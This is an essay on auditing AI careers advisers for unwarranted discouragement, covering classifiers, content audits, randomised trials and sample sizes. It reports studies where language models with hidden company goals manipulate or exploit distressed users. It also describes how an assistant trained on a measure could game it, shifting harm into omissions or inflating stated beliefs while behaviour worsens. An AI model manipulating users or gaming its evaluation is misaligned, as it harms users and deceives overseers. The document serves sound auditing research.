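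The figure of 46 is uncertain because it extends results from 130 headlines to more than 13,000 links, and because the experiments measured intentions, not vaccinations. If Facebook limited the spread of posts after fact-checkers flagged them, flagging also accounts for part of the gap. The fact-checkers were also looking for falsehood, while an auditor of careers advice would be looking for discouragement. However, CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, notes that headlines suggesting the vaccine was harmful lowered intentions whether or not they were true. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of each statement would miss that effect.

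### Can users report the problem themselves?

Auditors can't rely on users to report manipulative advice, because people often don't notice it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work, with one of three AI advisers. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

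In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time after talking to the adviser with only a hidden goal, 41.5% with the adviser that also had tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral adviser. In the financial decisions, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative advisers. The neutral adviser's rate there was 35.8% according to the abstract but 28.3% according to the results section. Even so, 76% to 87% of participants found the manipulative advisers helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one.

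The list of tactics made the adviser easier to notice but didn't make harmful choices more common. In the financial decisions, 29% of those who met the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without prompting, compared with 13% of those who met the adviser with only a hidden goal. The difference is about six people, so the evidence is weak. If the difference holds up, an audit that looks for recognisable tactics may miss an adviser that does just as much damage as one it catches.

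Asking people directly also has problems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) points out that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. To answer accurately, the nurse would also need to know how she would have felt after reading different advice.

Knowing about an adviser's interests may not protect people either. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. An auditor has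 to know which fund is better to judge those conversations, and needs the reference advice to judge careers advice for the same reason.

### How far does better reading go?

A trained classifier can find far more than a list of phrases can. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could recognise customer-service assistants that exploit people's troubles. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each. They recorded which option each of 15 language models recommended by default, then told the model that its company wanted customers to choose the other one.

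In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a company goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When given the goal of promoting the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used distress or financial strain to do so. With distressed customers, the assistants mostly presented the option as emotional relief. The consoling reply to the nurse would work similarly if it made giving up medical school feel like a relief.

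The project produced 619,600 labelled replies. The hardest task was separating replies that exploited the customer's situation from replies that promoted the same option on its merits. Exploitative replies made up half of the test set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best language-model judge, without training examples | 62% |
| Word and phrase counts, with training examples | 64% |
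| Fine-tuned classifier, reply only | 79% |
| Fine-tuned classifier, customer's message and reply | 83% |

The judges did no better than simple word counts. The best two were lightweight language models, so stronger ones might do better. Two other language models had produced the labels, which matched those of human annotators on 96% of the replies where both annotators agreed. These models had an advantage, because the researchers told them which option the company wanted and asked them to check each sentence. An auditor could similarly give a judge the reference advice and ask what the assistant's reply leaves out, instead of asking whether the reply sounds discouraging.

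Reading the customer's message also matters. Jiang and colleagues swapped the sentence about the customer's situation for its opposite and looked at replies that were exploitative for one customer but not for the other. On these pairs, a classifier given only the reply could do no better than guess, while one also given the customer's message was right 96% of the time. Similarly, an auditor can't tell whether a reply to the nurse omits anything relevant without knowing who she is and what she asked.

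The fine-tuned classifiers didn't rely only on stock phrases. The researchers had a language model paraphrase the replies without the phrases that best predicted exploitation, such as "given your". The classifiers' score fell by just 3.2 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace a phrase list with a classifier, but the paraphrasing model wasn't rewarded for fooling the classifier, as an assistant trained against one would be.

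Classifiers were worse at detection in customer situations that their training data didn't include. Classifiers trained on three situations and tested on a fourth scored 73, compared with 84 for classifiers trained on the same number of examples from all four. An auditor who trains a classifier on consolation might therefore be worse at detecting omissions.

The classifiers also made more mistakes with vulnerable customers. They missed 15% to 29% of the open-source models' exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those to other customers. The researchers suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies share many of the same words. If so, warm discouragement would be particularly hard to detect.

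When assistants were told to hide the company's goal, the classifiers could still detect exploitation but often couldn't determine whether the company had asked for it. That matters less for a wellbeing-optimizing system, which may have learned from its reward to discourage people without any such instruction. A more important limitation is that the study measured only what assistants wrote, so a reply correctly classified as exploitative may have no effect on the customer.

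### Why a falling flag rate can mislead

A classifier can misjudge many individual replies and still help estimate how common a problem is. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 10,000 replies lower expectations without justification, and a classifier catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 20% of the others. It flags 800 bad replies and 1,800 good ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags are mistakes.

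If the auditor knows both error rates, she can still recover the overall rate:

true rate = (flag rate − 0.2) / 0.6

The 0.6 is the difference between the share of bad replies the classifier flags (80%) and the share of good replies it flags (20%). Here the flag rate is 26%, so the formula gives 10%, which is correct. If the flag rate drops to 23% after developers penalise discouraging phrases, the formula gives 5%, and the problem seems to have halved.

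But displacement can change the error rates. Suppose the assistant still causes unwarranted lowering in 1,000 replies, but now through omissions, which the classifier catches only 50% of the time. The classifier flags 500 bad replies and the same 1,800 good ones, so the flag rate is again 23%. The auditor can't tell from this rate whether the assistant has improved or has only shifted to omissions. She needs to take a fresh sample from the new version, compare it carefully with reference advice and estimate the error rates again.

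### Finding an omission across a thousand replies

Every adviser leaves something out, so an assistant that doesn't mention bursaries in one reply may simply have used the space for something else. A corpus-level content audit can show whether such omissions form a pattern. For careers advice, it might work as follows.

1. The auditor writes a reference list of facts that good advice on the question could include, such as the admission rate for applicants like the nurse, the entrance exam, the length of training and the bursaries.
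2. She creates two users who differ in one trait that shouldn't affect those facts. For example, both are nurses with the same record, but one mentions that her parents are doctors and the other that hers are cleaners.
3. She sends each user's question to the assistant many times in separate conversations, because its replies vary.
4. For every reply, she records which facts on the list appear, which comes first and which career options the assistant ranks highest.
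5. She compares the counts between the two users and checks both against the reference list.

Suppose the assistant mentions bursaries in 70% of its replies to the doctors' daughter and 60% of its replies to the cleaners' daughter. An auditor learns almost nothing from a single reply that doesn't mention bursaries, because such replies are common for both users. The auditor can detect the 10-point gap by comparing many replies to each user.

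| Replies to each user | Observed gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | ±19 points |
| 200 | 10 points | ±9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | ±4 points |
| 5,000 | 10 points | ±2 points |

The gap could easily be due to chance with 50 replies to each user, but this is very unlikely with 1,000. The auditor must also allow for the number of facts she checks, because if she tests 25 facts at the usual 5% threshold, she should expect one or two false alarms even when the assistant treats both users alike. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests.

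Comparing users can't reveal an omission that affects everyone. If the assistant never mentions bursaries, the gap between the two nurses is zero, and only the reference list shows the omission. To check for displacement, the auditor should also put the same questions to a version of the assistant trained without the phrase penalty. If that version mentions bursaries in 65% of replies and the penalised version in 45%, omissions, which the penalty doesn't flag, have become more common.

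### What an audit of real advice looks like

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* found that models recommended lower salaries for women, and it also examined what else they told people to negotiate. In the first part of this audit, the researchers asked the models open-ended questions, extracted 139,151 mentions of employment terms from the answers and sorted them into categories. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, while advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement.

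Open-ended answers are realistic but hard to compare, because each covers different topics. The researchers therefore used the first part to make a list of 25 terms and preregistered their predictions. They then had four models rank the list for candidates who differed only in their first names and pronouns. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 24 of the 25 terms ranked differently for women and men. The models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men.

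A woman advised to ask about remote work can't see that a man with the same record was advised to ask for shares in the company. The models had no information about the candidates' families or preferences, but the terms they prioritized closely followed traditional gender roles. When 500 American adults rated how strongly they associated each term with caregivers or breadwinners, their ratings correlated at 0.71, ignoring the sign, with the gaps between the models' advice to women and men.

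The models might have been predicting what women and men tend to want. The researchers reply that using a group average to advise someone who hasn't stated a preference is still discrimination, even if the average is accurate. Whether this counts as unwarranted lowering depends on whether reference advice would have made the same assumption, and a good adviser would probably ask the candidate what she wanted.

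Results from one system may not carry over to another. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the average salary gap in the name-only test was about $1,600 with Llama 3.3 70B but almost $16,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found a gender gap in the opposite direction. Based on signs of identity in users' writing, models recommended higher salaries for women than for men, but lower ones for non-White applicants than for White applicants. Differences in the models or in how users revealed their identity might explain the conflicting results. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, more than half of the tested combinations of occupation, seniority and type of identity had at least one statistically significant difference in salary advice.

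Tone is harder to measure than salaries or lists. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) audits GPT-4 and LLaMA on requests for career advice. Current models rarely refuse such requests, so an auditor would learn little from comparing refusals. Two people can both receive useful answers, but one answer may sound more confident about the person's prospects. To measure that difference, an auditor needs a classifier or a judge, whose errors become errors in the audit.

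Auditors can also compare whole collections of replies without reducing them to a single number. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) gives a statistical method for finding differences between two sets of documents. If a randomised experiment produced the two sets, the differences are causal effects. In the audit of the two nurses, the auditor controls what each user writes, so she can conclude that the difference in replies is due to the parents' jobs. She couldn't do that with ordinary chat logs, where the children of doctors and cleaners may ask different questions.

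Even a large audit finds only differences along the traits the auditor thought to vary. In the booking experiment's companion task, a chatbot learned to give bad therapy advice to users with a particular favourite colour. An audit that varied only gender, race and age could have missed this.

### Which features of a message cause the effect?

An auditor who knows that an assistant omits bursaries more often for some users still doesn't know whether the omission changes anyone's plans. Text-as-treatment methods address this by estimating whether, and how much, a feature of a text (the "treatment") affects what readers do. *CausalNLP* (2021), which presents software for such analyses, lists sentiment, politeness and readability among the features that could serve as treatments.

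In the simplest version, researchers collect many replies, record the features of each, randomly assign people to read them, and compare the readers' responses. This goes beyond a content audit because researchers must measure people as well as messages. Unlike testing each message separately, this method lets researchers learn which features matter and look for them in untested messages.

Random assignment alone doesn't separate one feature from another. Suppose these percentages of readers plan to apply to medical school after reading four types of reply:

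| | Bursaries mentioned | Bursaries omitted |
|---|---|---|
| No consolation | 60% | 52% |
| Consolation | 57% | 49% |

Consolation lowers the share of readers who plan to apply by 3 percentage points, and omitting bursaries lowers it by 8. But suppose 80% of the consoling replies also omit bursaries, while only 20% of the others do. Then 50.6% of people who read a consoling reply plan to apply, compared with 58.4% of those who read other replies. An auditor who simply compared the two groups would attribute the whole 7.8-point gap to consolation, more than twice its real effect. Developers who acted on that result would penalise consolation and leave the more harmful omission of bursaries uncorrected.

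An auditor can separate the effect of consolation from the effect of omitting bursaries by comparing consoling replies with other replies that treat bursaries in the same way. This works only if some replies of each kind mention bursaries and some omit them. If every consoling reply omits bursaries and every other reply mentions them, no analysis of those replies can separate the two effects. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, and *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) notes that recent research on text has taken up the problem.

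Researchers can create the missing combinations by asking a language model to rewrite the replies, for example by removing the consolation and keeping everything else. They must then check that the model hasn't also made the replies shorter or more confident. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* describes how Imai and Nakamura use a generative model to produce or reproduce the texts, then use the model's internal representation of each text when estimating the effect.

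After a penalty has removed the obvious features, researchers probably won't know in advance which others to examine. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) offers a framework for discovering features from the texts themselves, but warns that this can lead to overfitting, in which an analysis mistakes chance patterns for real ones. Someone who searches 500 features for a link with readers' plans will find some links by chance. One safeguard is to search for features in half the data and estimate their effects only in the other half.

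The vaccine study shows how an auditor could test a few messages and use the results to predict the effects of many others. A separate group of people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. MIT Sloan reports that one quality, how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine could damage a person's health, reliably predicted the headline's effect. The researchers could then predict the effects of thousands of untested headlines.

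An auditor could do the same with careers advice, testing perhaps 200 replies on readers and using the results to score 100,000 more. The scores would be reliable only if the new replies resembled the tested ones. If all 200 replies gave the admission rate in the first sentence, the auditor would have no estimate of how putting it last affects readers. If a phrase penalty later pushed the assistant towards that ordering, the predicted harm could stay at zero until someone tested the new replies on readers.

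## How would an audit measure the effect on people?

An auditor would randomly assign people to receive advice from the assistant, reference advice or no advice, and compare what each group expects, aims for, would settle for and does. The comparison with reference advice matters most because it separates the effect of honest bad news from unwarranted lowering of expectations. A few hundred people per group are enough if the effect is moderate, but more than 100,000 per group are needed if the assistant discourages only a small minority whom the auditor can't identify.

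Nobody appears to have run this trial on an AI adviser. The designs and measures below come from experiments on job search, rural poverty, charitable giving and healthcare. Those experiments show that the parts of such a trial work, but not what the result would be for an AI adviser.

### The trial

For the nurse's question, the trial could run as follows.

1. The auditor publishes her measures and her planned analysis.
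2. She recruits nurses who are considering medical school and asks each one what she expects, what she aims for and what she would settle for.
3. She randomly assigns each nurse to one of three conversations: with the assistant, with a source of reference advice in an identical chat window, or about something unrelated to careers.
4. She repeats the questions straight after the conversation and again a month later.
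5. With the nurses' consent, she checks who registered for the entrance exam and who applied.
6. She compares the groups as she assigned them, including the nurses who closed the chat early.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that comes close to this design. People decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a person, and a control group had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told the advice groups whether they were talking to an AI or a person. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. But only the advice groups stated a preference before the conversation, while the control group decided straight away, so any difference from the control group could partly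 reflect answering twice. An audit should ask everyone the same questions at the same points. The auditor could also skip the opening questions for a random half of each group to see whether that changes the result, because a nurse who has just typed "60%" may feel bound to stick to it.

The unrelated conversation in step 3 is a placebo. *The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used one with 2,112 people in a remote district of Ethiopia. One group watched documentaries about local people who had worked their way out of poverty, the placebo group watched an entertainment programme, and a third group watched nothing. Five years later, the placebo group still reported about 30 minutes less leisure a day than the group that watched nothing. Taking part can evidently change people's answers or behaviour, whatever the content.

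Step 6 is needed because nurses who finish a discouraging conversation may differ from those who give up on it, so comparing only the finishers would undo the randomisation. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which reports a healthcare experiment, therefore bases its main results on which patients had access to a chatbot, whether or not they used it. This dilutes the measured effect. If 65% of the nurses read the assistant's reply and it lowers their estimates by 17 points, the average for the whole group falls by about 11 points.

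The healthcare paper also considers whether doctors might pass the chatbot's influence on to patients who didn't have the chatbot. Nurses on the same ward could also spread its influence by talking to each other. The auditor can prevent this by assigning all the nurses on a ward to the same group, but she then needs a larger sample.

### What to ask

| Measure | Question for the nurse |
|---|---|
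| Expectation | If you applied this year, what are the chances that a medical school would offer you a place? |
| Aspiration | What job would you like to have in 15 years? |
| Lowest acceptable outcome | What is the lowest monthly salary you would accept in your next job? |
| Later acts | None: exam and application records supply the answer |

An audit that measured only people's beliefs could miss most of the effect. In a trial with the French public employment service, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, sent short recommendations to some of 52,465 job seekers. They asked people to estimate their chances of finding a job within set periods, the lowest salary they would accept and the hours they spent searching, and took data on applications from official records. One message told people whom an algorithm had classified as pessimists that half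 of job seekers search for at least 10 hours a week. If the lowest wage they would accept was below what was typical for their occupation and region, the message also named a higher wage to aim for. Afterwards, these people's beliefs about the job market had hardly changed, but they searched for about 0.9 hours more a week and their lowest acceptable wage rose by 1.9%, or roughly €39 a month.

The French message was meant to encourage people. If discouragement works the same way, an assistant could make the nurse less likely to apply without changing her 40% estimate.

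For *The Search for Good Jobs* (2023), Bandiera, Bassi and colleagues followed young job seekers in Uganda for six years. Some received vocational training, and some of those trainees were also offered matching with employers. According to Crépon and colleagues' summary, job seekers who got the offer took silence from employers as a bad sign. The discouraged trainees searched less, turned to lower-quality firms and ended up with worse jobs than trainees without the offer. The auditor should therefore record where the nurse applies as well as whether she does.

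Aspirations are the hardest of the four to measure. *The Power and Roots of Aspirations* (Fruttero, Muller and Calvo-González, 2025) finds no agreed method in economics. *Measuring Aspirations* (Bernard and Taffesse, 2012) describes one of the better-tested instruments, which asks about several areas of life and weights each by how much it matters to the respondent. The Ethiopian trial used a version of it. Interviewers asked people what level of income, assets and education for their oldest child they would like to achieve, then what level they thought they would reach in ten years. When researchers asked the same people the aspiration questions two weeks apart, the correlations between their answers ranged from 0.77 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That reliability depended on experienced interviewers, which an online audit won't have.

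The Ethiopian answers also show why an audit needs to ask about both aspirations and expectations. People aspired to an average income of about $22,400 a year but expected about $5,100, and the overall scores for aspirations and expectations correlated at only 0.42. A few very high answers inflated the average aspiration; the median was $4,488. An auditor who relied on averages could therefore mistake a few extreme answers for a change in the whole group.

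Psychologists already have an alternative in Snyder's Hope Scale, on which people rate how determined they are to reach their goals and how many ways they can see to reach them. Behmanush, Akhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Hope, Aspirations, and the Impact of LLMs on Female Programming Learners*, adapted it for 136 women in Afghanistan who were studying programming online while the authorities restricted women's education. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between items, was 0.78 for the eight scored items, above the conventional minimum of 0.70. The two halves of the scale fell just short, at 0.67 and 0.68.

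The Hope Scale has a serious flaw for this purpose because it measures how hopefully people pursue their goals, not how high the goals are. If the assistant persuades the nurse to seek a promotion on her ward instead of going to medical school, she may feel more determined and see more ways forward, so her score could rise as her aspiration falls. Scoring written goals has the same weakness. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered trial with 543 people, scored goals and planned actions for components that are effective according to psychological theories. A precise plan to become a ward manager would score well on that test. An auditor could still use the Hope Scale by tying every item to medical school, but would also need the question about the aim itself.

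### Separating honest bad news from unwarranted lowering

The first version of the nurse's example assumed that she would accept reference advice in full and end at 40%. Real readers often hold on to part of what they believed, so suppose that reference advice leaves nurses like her at 42% on average. The trial might then produce these results:

| Group | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
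|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | 60% | 60% |
| Reference advice | 60% | 42% |
| Assistant | 60% | 25% |

The assistant lowered expectations by 35 points. Accurate and complete reference advice would have lowered them by 18, so 18 of the points are correction and the other 17 are unwarranted. Comparing the assistant's 25% with the true 40% would give 15 points, but even the reference advice doesn't bring people's expectations all the way down to 40%, so the assistant shouldn't be held to that standard.

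An auditor who counted the whole 35-point drop as harm would be penalizing honesty, because the reference adviser lowers expectations too, by 18 points. By that standard, the best adviser would be one who tells every nurse that her 60% is fine. Compared with the reference advice, that would leave her expectations 18 points too high. This error matters too, since Fruttero and colleagues warn that high aspirations can backfire when people lack the opportunities to meet them.

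The French data suggest that honest advice may have to lower many job seekers' expectations. Crépon and colleagues classified about two-thirds of their sample as optimists. In the control group, the optimists put their chance of finding a job within three months at 59% on average, but only 31% of them found one. A truthful adviser would have disappointed most of these people, and an audit without a reference group would have recorded their disappointment as damage.

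The auditor needs the third group, which has an unrelated conversation, to interpret results for people who start out pessimistic. Suppose a nurse thinks her chance of success is 20%, and reference advice would raise her estimate to 38%. If the assistant leaves her estimate at 20%, she ends 18 points below the reference group, but only because the assistant failed to encourage her. The third group also stays at 20%, which shows the auditor that the assistant didn't actively discourage her.

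Averages can also hide harm. If the assistant leaves half the nurses at 25% and the other half at 59%, the average is 42%, the same as for reference advice. The auditor should therefore compare the whole spread of answers, for example the share of nurses who end below 30% after each kind of advice. She can't identify which nurses the assistant harmed, because nobody can see how a given nurse would have answered after different advice.

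### Who sets the reference when the odds are disputed?

The calculation is only as accurate as the reference advice. Nobody can observe one nurse's true chance of admission, but Crépon and colleagues point out that the success rate of a group of similar people estimates the group's average chance. An auditor could use the admission rate of past applicants with records like the nurse's. That estimate is open to dispute, because nurses who applied may have been better prepared than those who only considered it, and the rate depends on how the auditor defines "similar". If an earlier version of the assistant discouraged all but the strongest candidates from applying, the past rate would be too high for today's readers.

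The best way to handle a dispute is to use more than one reference. Suppose an admissions office puts the nurse's chance at 45% and an independent careers service puts it at 30%. Each writes its advice before seeing any of the assistant's replies, and the auditor tests both pieces of advice on readers. If those readers end at 46% and 33%, and readers of the assistant's replies end at 25%, the results imply between 8 and 21 points of unwarranted lowering. The size is uncertain, but the assistant is too discouraging by either reference. If the assistant had left readers at 38%, it would be 8 points too discouraging by one reference and 5 points too encouraging by the other, and the auditor should report that she can't tell whether it lowered expectations too far. The developer can comment on the references but shouldn't choose between them.

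People also disagree about what complete advice includes. The French service gave its wage benchmark only to people whose own minimum was below it, because it feared that others would find the figure demotivating, though it was equally true for them. Read strictly, "complete" advice would include the benchmark for everyone, but a caseworker might defend leaving it out. An auditor can publish the list of facts in the reference advice so that critics can see where they disagree.

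### How many people does it take?

For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where n is the number of people per group and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a true effect of that size four times out of five.

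| Difference, d | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If nurses' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 17-point gap is a d of 0.68, and 34 people per group would be enough to detect it. A subtle message is unlikely to have an effect that large. If roughly half of nurses apply, the auditor would need about 20,000 per group to detect a 1.4-point change in the share who apply, which is the average effect of the American government nudges.

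The formula also shows that a null result from a small study rules out little. The charity experiment had roughly 150 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations. In the Afghan study, women with access to language models scored 33.2 out of 40 for hope, and those without scored 32.2. That gap of 0.26 standard deviations could easily be due to chance, because with groups of 73 and 63 women, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.48 or more. Access wasn't randomly assigned, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown what caused it.

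The worst case for an auditor is an assistant that discourages only a few people. A chatbot can learn to do this when only 2% of its users reward bad behaviour. If 2% of nurses shift by 0.5 standard deviations and nobody else shifts, the average shift is 0.01 standard deviations. The trial would then need about 157,000 people per group to detect the effect, compared with 63 per group if it included only the nurses who are harmed.

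Targeting susceptible people reduces the size of the trial the most. Suppose a short screening questionnaire picks out 10% of nurses, including everyone susceptible. If one in five of the selected nurses is susceptible, the average shift across the selected nurses is 0.1, and the trial needs 1,570 per group. The auditor has to screen 31,400 nurses to fill two groups, but that costs much less than running a trial with 314,000. Crépon and colleagues found a concentrated effect of this kind. Their message added 1.6 hours of weekly search among pessimists who had been searching for less than 10 hours, and no detectable amount among the rest. But they knew which group to examine because the message named 10 hours as a benchmark. An auditor who doesn't know which trait the assistant responds to may screen for the wrong one.

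The auditor can also reduce the required sample by adjusting for covariates, which are facts about people recorded before the conversation. If covariates explain a share R² of the variation in later answers, the required sample shrinks by about that share. In the French follow-up, people's earlier answers and occupations explained about 34% of the variation in search effort and 71% of the variation in the lowest acceptable wage. At those rates, the 1,570 nurses per group would fall to about 1,040 for search effort and 460 for the lowest acceptable wage. This takes almost no extra work, since the auditor has asked the opening questions anyway. The untargeted trial would still need about 46,000 people per group, even at 71%.

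Repeated measures save less than one might expect. Averaging k answers from the same person multiplies the required sample by

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

where ρ is the correlation between the answers. With four follow-ups and a correlation of 0.77, the lowest reliability in the Ethiopian test, 1,570 becomes 1,300. With a noisier measure whose answers correlate at 0.3, it becomes about 750.

The number of people needed falls much further when each person can experience every condition. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant made ten decisions: three without AI, three after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, three after a chat with one whose instructions made it more sycophantic, and one under a condition chosen at random from these three. If a person's answers under two conditions correlate at 0.5, a trial in which each person experiences both conditions once needs about 790 people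 to detect a difference of 0.1, instead of 3,140. This design suits small, separate decisions but not the nurse's question about her career, because she would still remember the first reply when she read the second.

### Follow-up and shifting scales

A trial that ends with the conversation may miss effects that develop later. In Ethiopia, the documentaries raised aspirations by 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations after five years. Estimates from immediately after the screening and six months later were smaller and noisier, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the true effect was the same throughout. The researchers suggest that people start investing, see results and then aim higher. Discouragement might build up in the same way, since a nurse who doesn't apply never gets a result that could restore her confidence. The comparison is limited because most people in that district watched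 television about once a year, if at all, so one screening could be memorable.

Official records are the best remedy for missing survey answers, because they accumulate whether or not people reply. Crépon and colleagues got usable follow-up answers from only about 24% of their sample, but they could see everyone's applications on the employment service's platform. They used these records to test their statistical corrections for missing answers. When they applied the corrections to the records of people who resembled the survey respondents, they got nearly the same results as from the full records. An audit needs a check like this, because the most discouraged nurses may be the least likely to reply. Developers can't hold every release for five years, so they would have to decide based on early results while the auditor keeps following the records.

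Longer exposure is different from longer follow-up. People may consult a careers assistant for months, and a single chat can't reproduce that. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes every day for 28 days, with daily reminders. The trial shows that a month of exposure is practical.

People can also shift the scale on which they answer. Before the conversation, the nurse might rate her ambition at 8 out of 10, with surgery as a 10. If the assistant persuades her that running a ward is the most she can hope for, she may come to think of that as a 10 and still answer 8, even though her aim has fallen. The best remedy is to ask in concrete units, as the Ethiopian interviewers did with money and years of schooling. They first asked for people's current level, to help them picture the amounts. If the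 auditor has to use a rating, each nurse can rate the ambition of the same fictional colleague before and after the conversation. If her rating of the colleague rises, she has probably shifted her scale.

### Ethics and access

An audit of a discouraging assistant may put a participant off a career that would have suited her. Williams and colleagues kept real people out of their experiments on manipulative chatbots partly for this reason. An auditor can limit the harm by testing only systems that the public already uses, telling participants that the advice may be poor, and giving everyone the reference advice at the end. But once every nurse has read the reference advice, the auditor can't learn what the assistant's advice alone would have done. If the nurses are considering medical school, the auditor could follow the groups until a few weeks before the exam deadline and then give everyone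 the reference advice. This gives up the long-term comparison but lets the nurses see the reference advice while they can still act on it.

Where possible, a better design is to recruit nurses who have already consulted the assistant on their own and give a random half of them the reference advice as well. This way, the audit doesn't expose anyone to additional discouragement. If expectations average 25% among nurses who saw only the assistant's reply and 39% among those who also saw the reference advice, the 14-point gap probably understates the unwarranted lowering, because the assistant's reply may still influence nurses after they read the reference advice.

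Outside auditors can't assign a company's customers to different versions of its assistant. They can recruit their own participants, as the charity experiment did through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and send them to the public product. That measures the current version's effect, but it can't show whether a phrase penalty changed the effect, because auditors don't have the version without the penalty. They could imitate that version with different instructions, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did to make a chatbot more agreeable, but a model that follows an instruction may not behave like one that training has changed. The best solution is for the developer to supply frozen copies from before and after the penalty, while the auditor controls who talks to which copy and keeps the results until the analysis is finished. Without such access, an outsider can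 still compare the assistant's advice to different invented users, as *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* did, but this doesn't measure the effect on people.

### Could simulated users replace the participants?

Using language models to play the users would avoid the ethical problem and make a sample of 157,000 affordable, but recent evidence suggests that they may not estimate the effect accurately. In the largest test, described in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li (2026) had three language models simulate the answers of 59,508 real participants in an earlier experiment across 62 countries. The realism of the simulated answers was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the experiment's effect. Choosing the models, prompts or populations that gave the most realistic answers could even make the estimated effect less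 accurate. Two further experiments with 20,785 people showed the same pattern.

A developer could therefore build simulated nurses whose starting estimates average 60%, with the same spread as those of real nurses, and still learn little about how much a consoling reply would change real nurses' estimates.

Simulated users can also react where people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, reports that language models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of effects that weren't significant in human samples, depending on the model. An auditor who tested a reordered reply on simulated nurses might find harm that doesn't exist. A larger sample of simulated nurses wouldn't help, because it would only measure the simulation's reaction more precisely.

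*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, stand in for people in a test of software that infers a person's preferred writing style. When the researchers repeated the test with people, the results differed greatly. Part of the difference came from human habits that the simulation hadn't reproduced, such as settling for a text that was good enough. Newer models may simulate people better, but Li's result means that more lifelike answers wouldn't prove that they do.

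Simulated users are still useful for rehearsing a trial, finding confusing questions and choosing which replies to test on people first. Before relying on them for more, an auditor should take several replies about careers that she has already tested on people and check that the simulated users reproduce their effects. She should repeat the check when the assistant changes, since the new version may discourage people in ways the earlier replies didn't.

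### When developers train on the effect

Once developers can measure unwarranted lowering, they will want to train the assistant to reduce it. This is a better target than a list of phrases, but Goodhart's law still applies. Suppose they reward the assistant when people's estimates at the end of the chat are close to the reference group's. The assistant might learn to describe the lost weekends and missed birthdays at length, then close by repeating that four in ten applicants like the nurse get a place. With that figure fresh in her mind, she answers 42%. If 50% of the reference group later register for the exam but only 41% of the assistant's group do, the assistant has put off 9 nurses in every 100, and the measure does not detect it.

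No experiment appears to have tested this, but in the French trial people's behaviour changed while their stated beliefs barely did, a gap that a system could exploit.

The remedy is to hold out some measures, which developers never use in the reward or to choose between versions. A reworded version of the trained question makes a poor held-out measure, because whatever inflates one answer will probably inflate the other. Good held-out measures differ from the trained one in kind and timing. If the developers train on estimates at the end of the chat, the auditor could hold out people's lowest acceptable salary a month later and their exam registrations in September. A widening gap between the trained measure and the held-out ones would be a warning that the assistant is learning to inflate answers to the trained question.

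Held-out measures also become less reliable when developers repeatedly revise the assistant in response to the results, because this selects for versions that do well on those measures. Luck alone can produce apparent progress. If developers test 20 equally good versions on 1,570 people each, the best-scoring version will seem about 0.05 standard deviations better than it is. Testing that version on new participants removes this error, but it doesn't help if the assistant has adapted to the measure itself. To detect such adaptation, the auditor needs at least one measure whose results the developers don't see until they have committed to a version.

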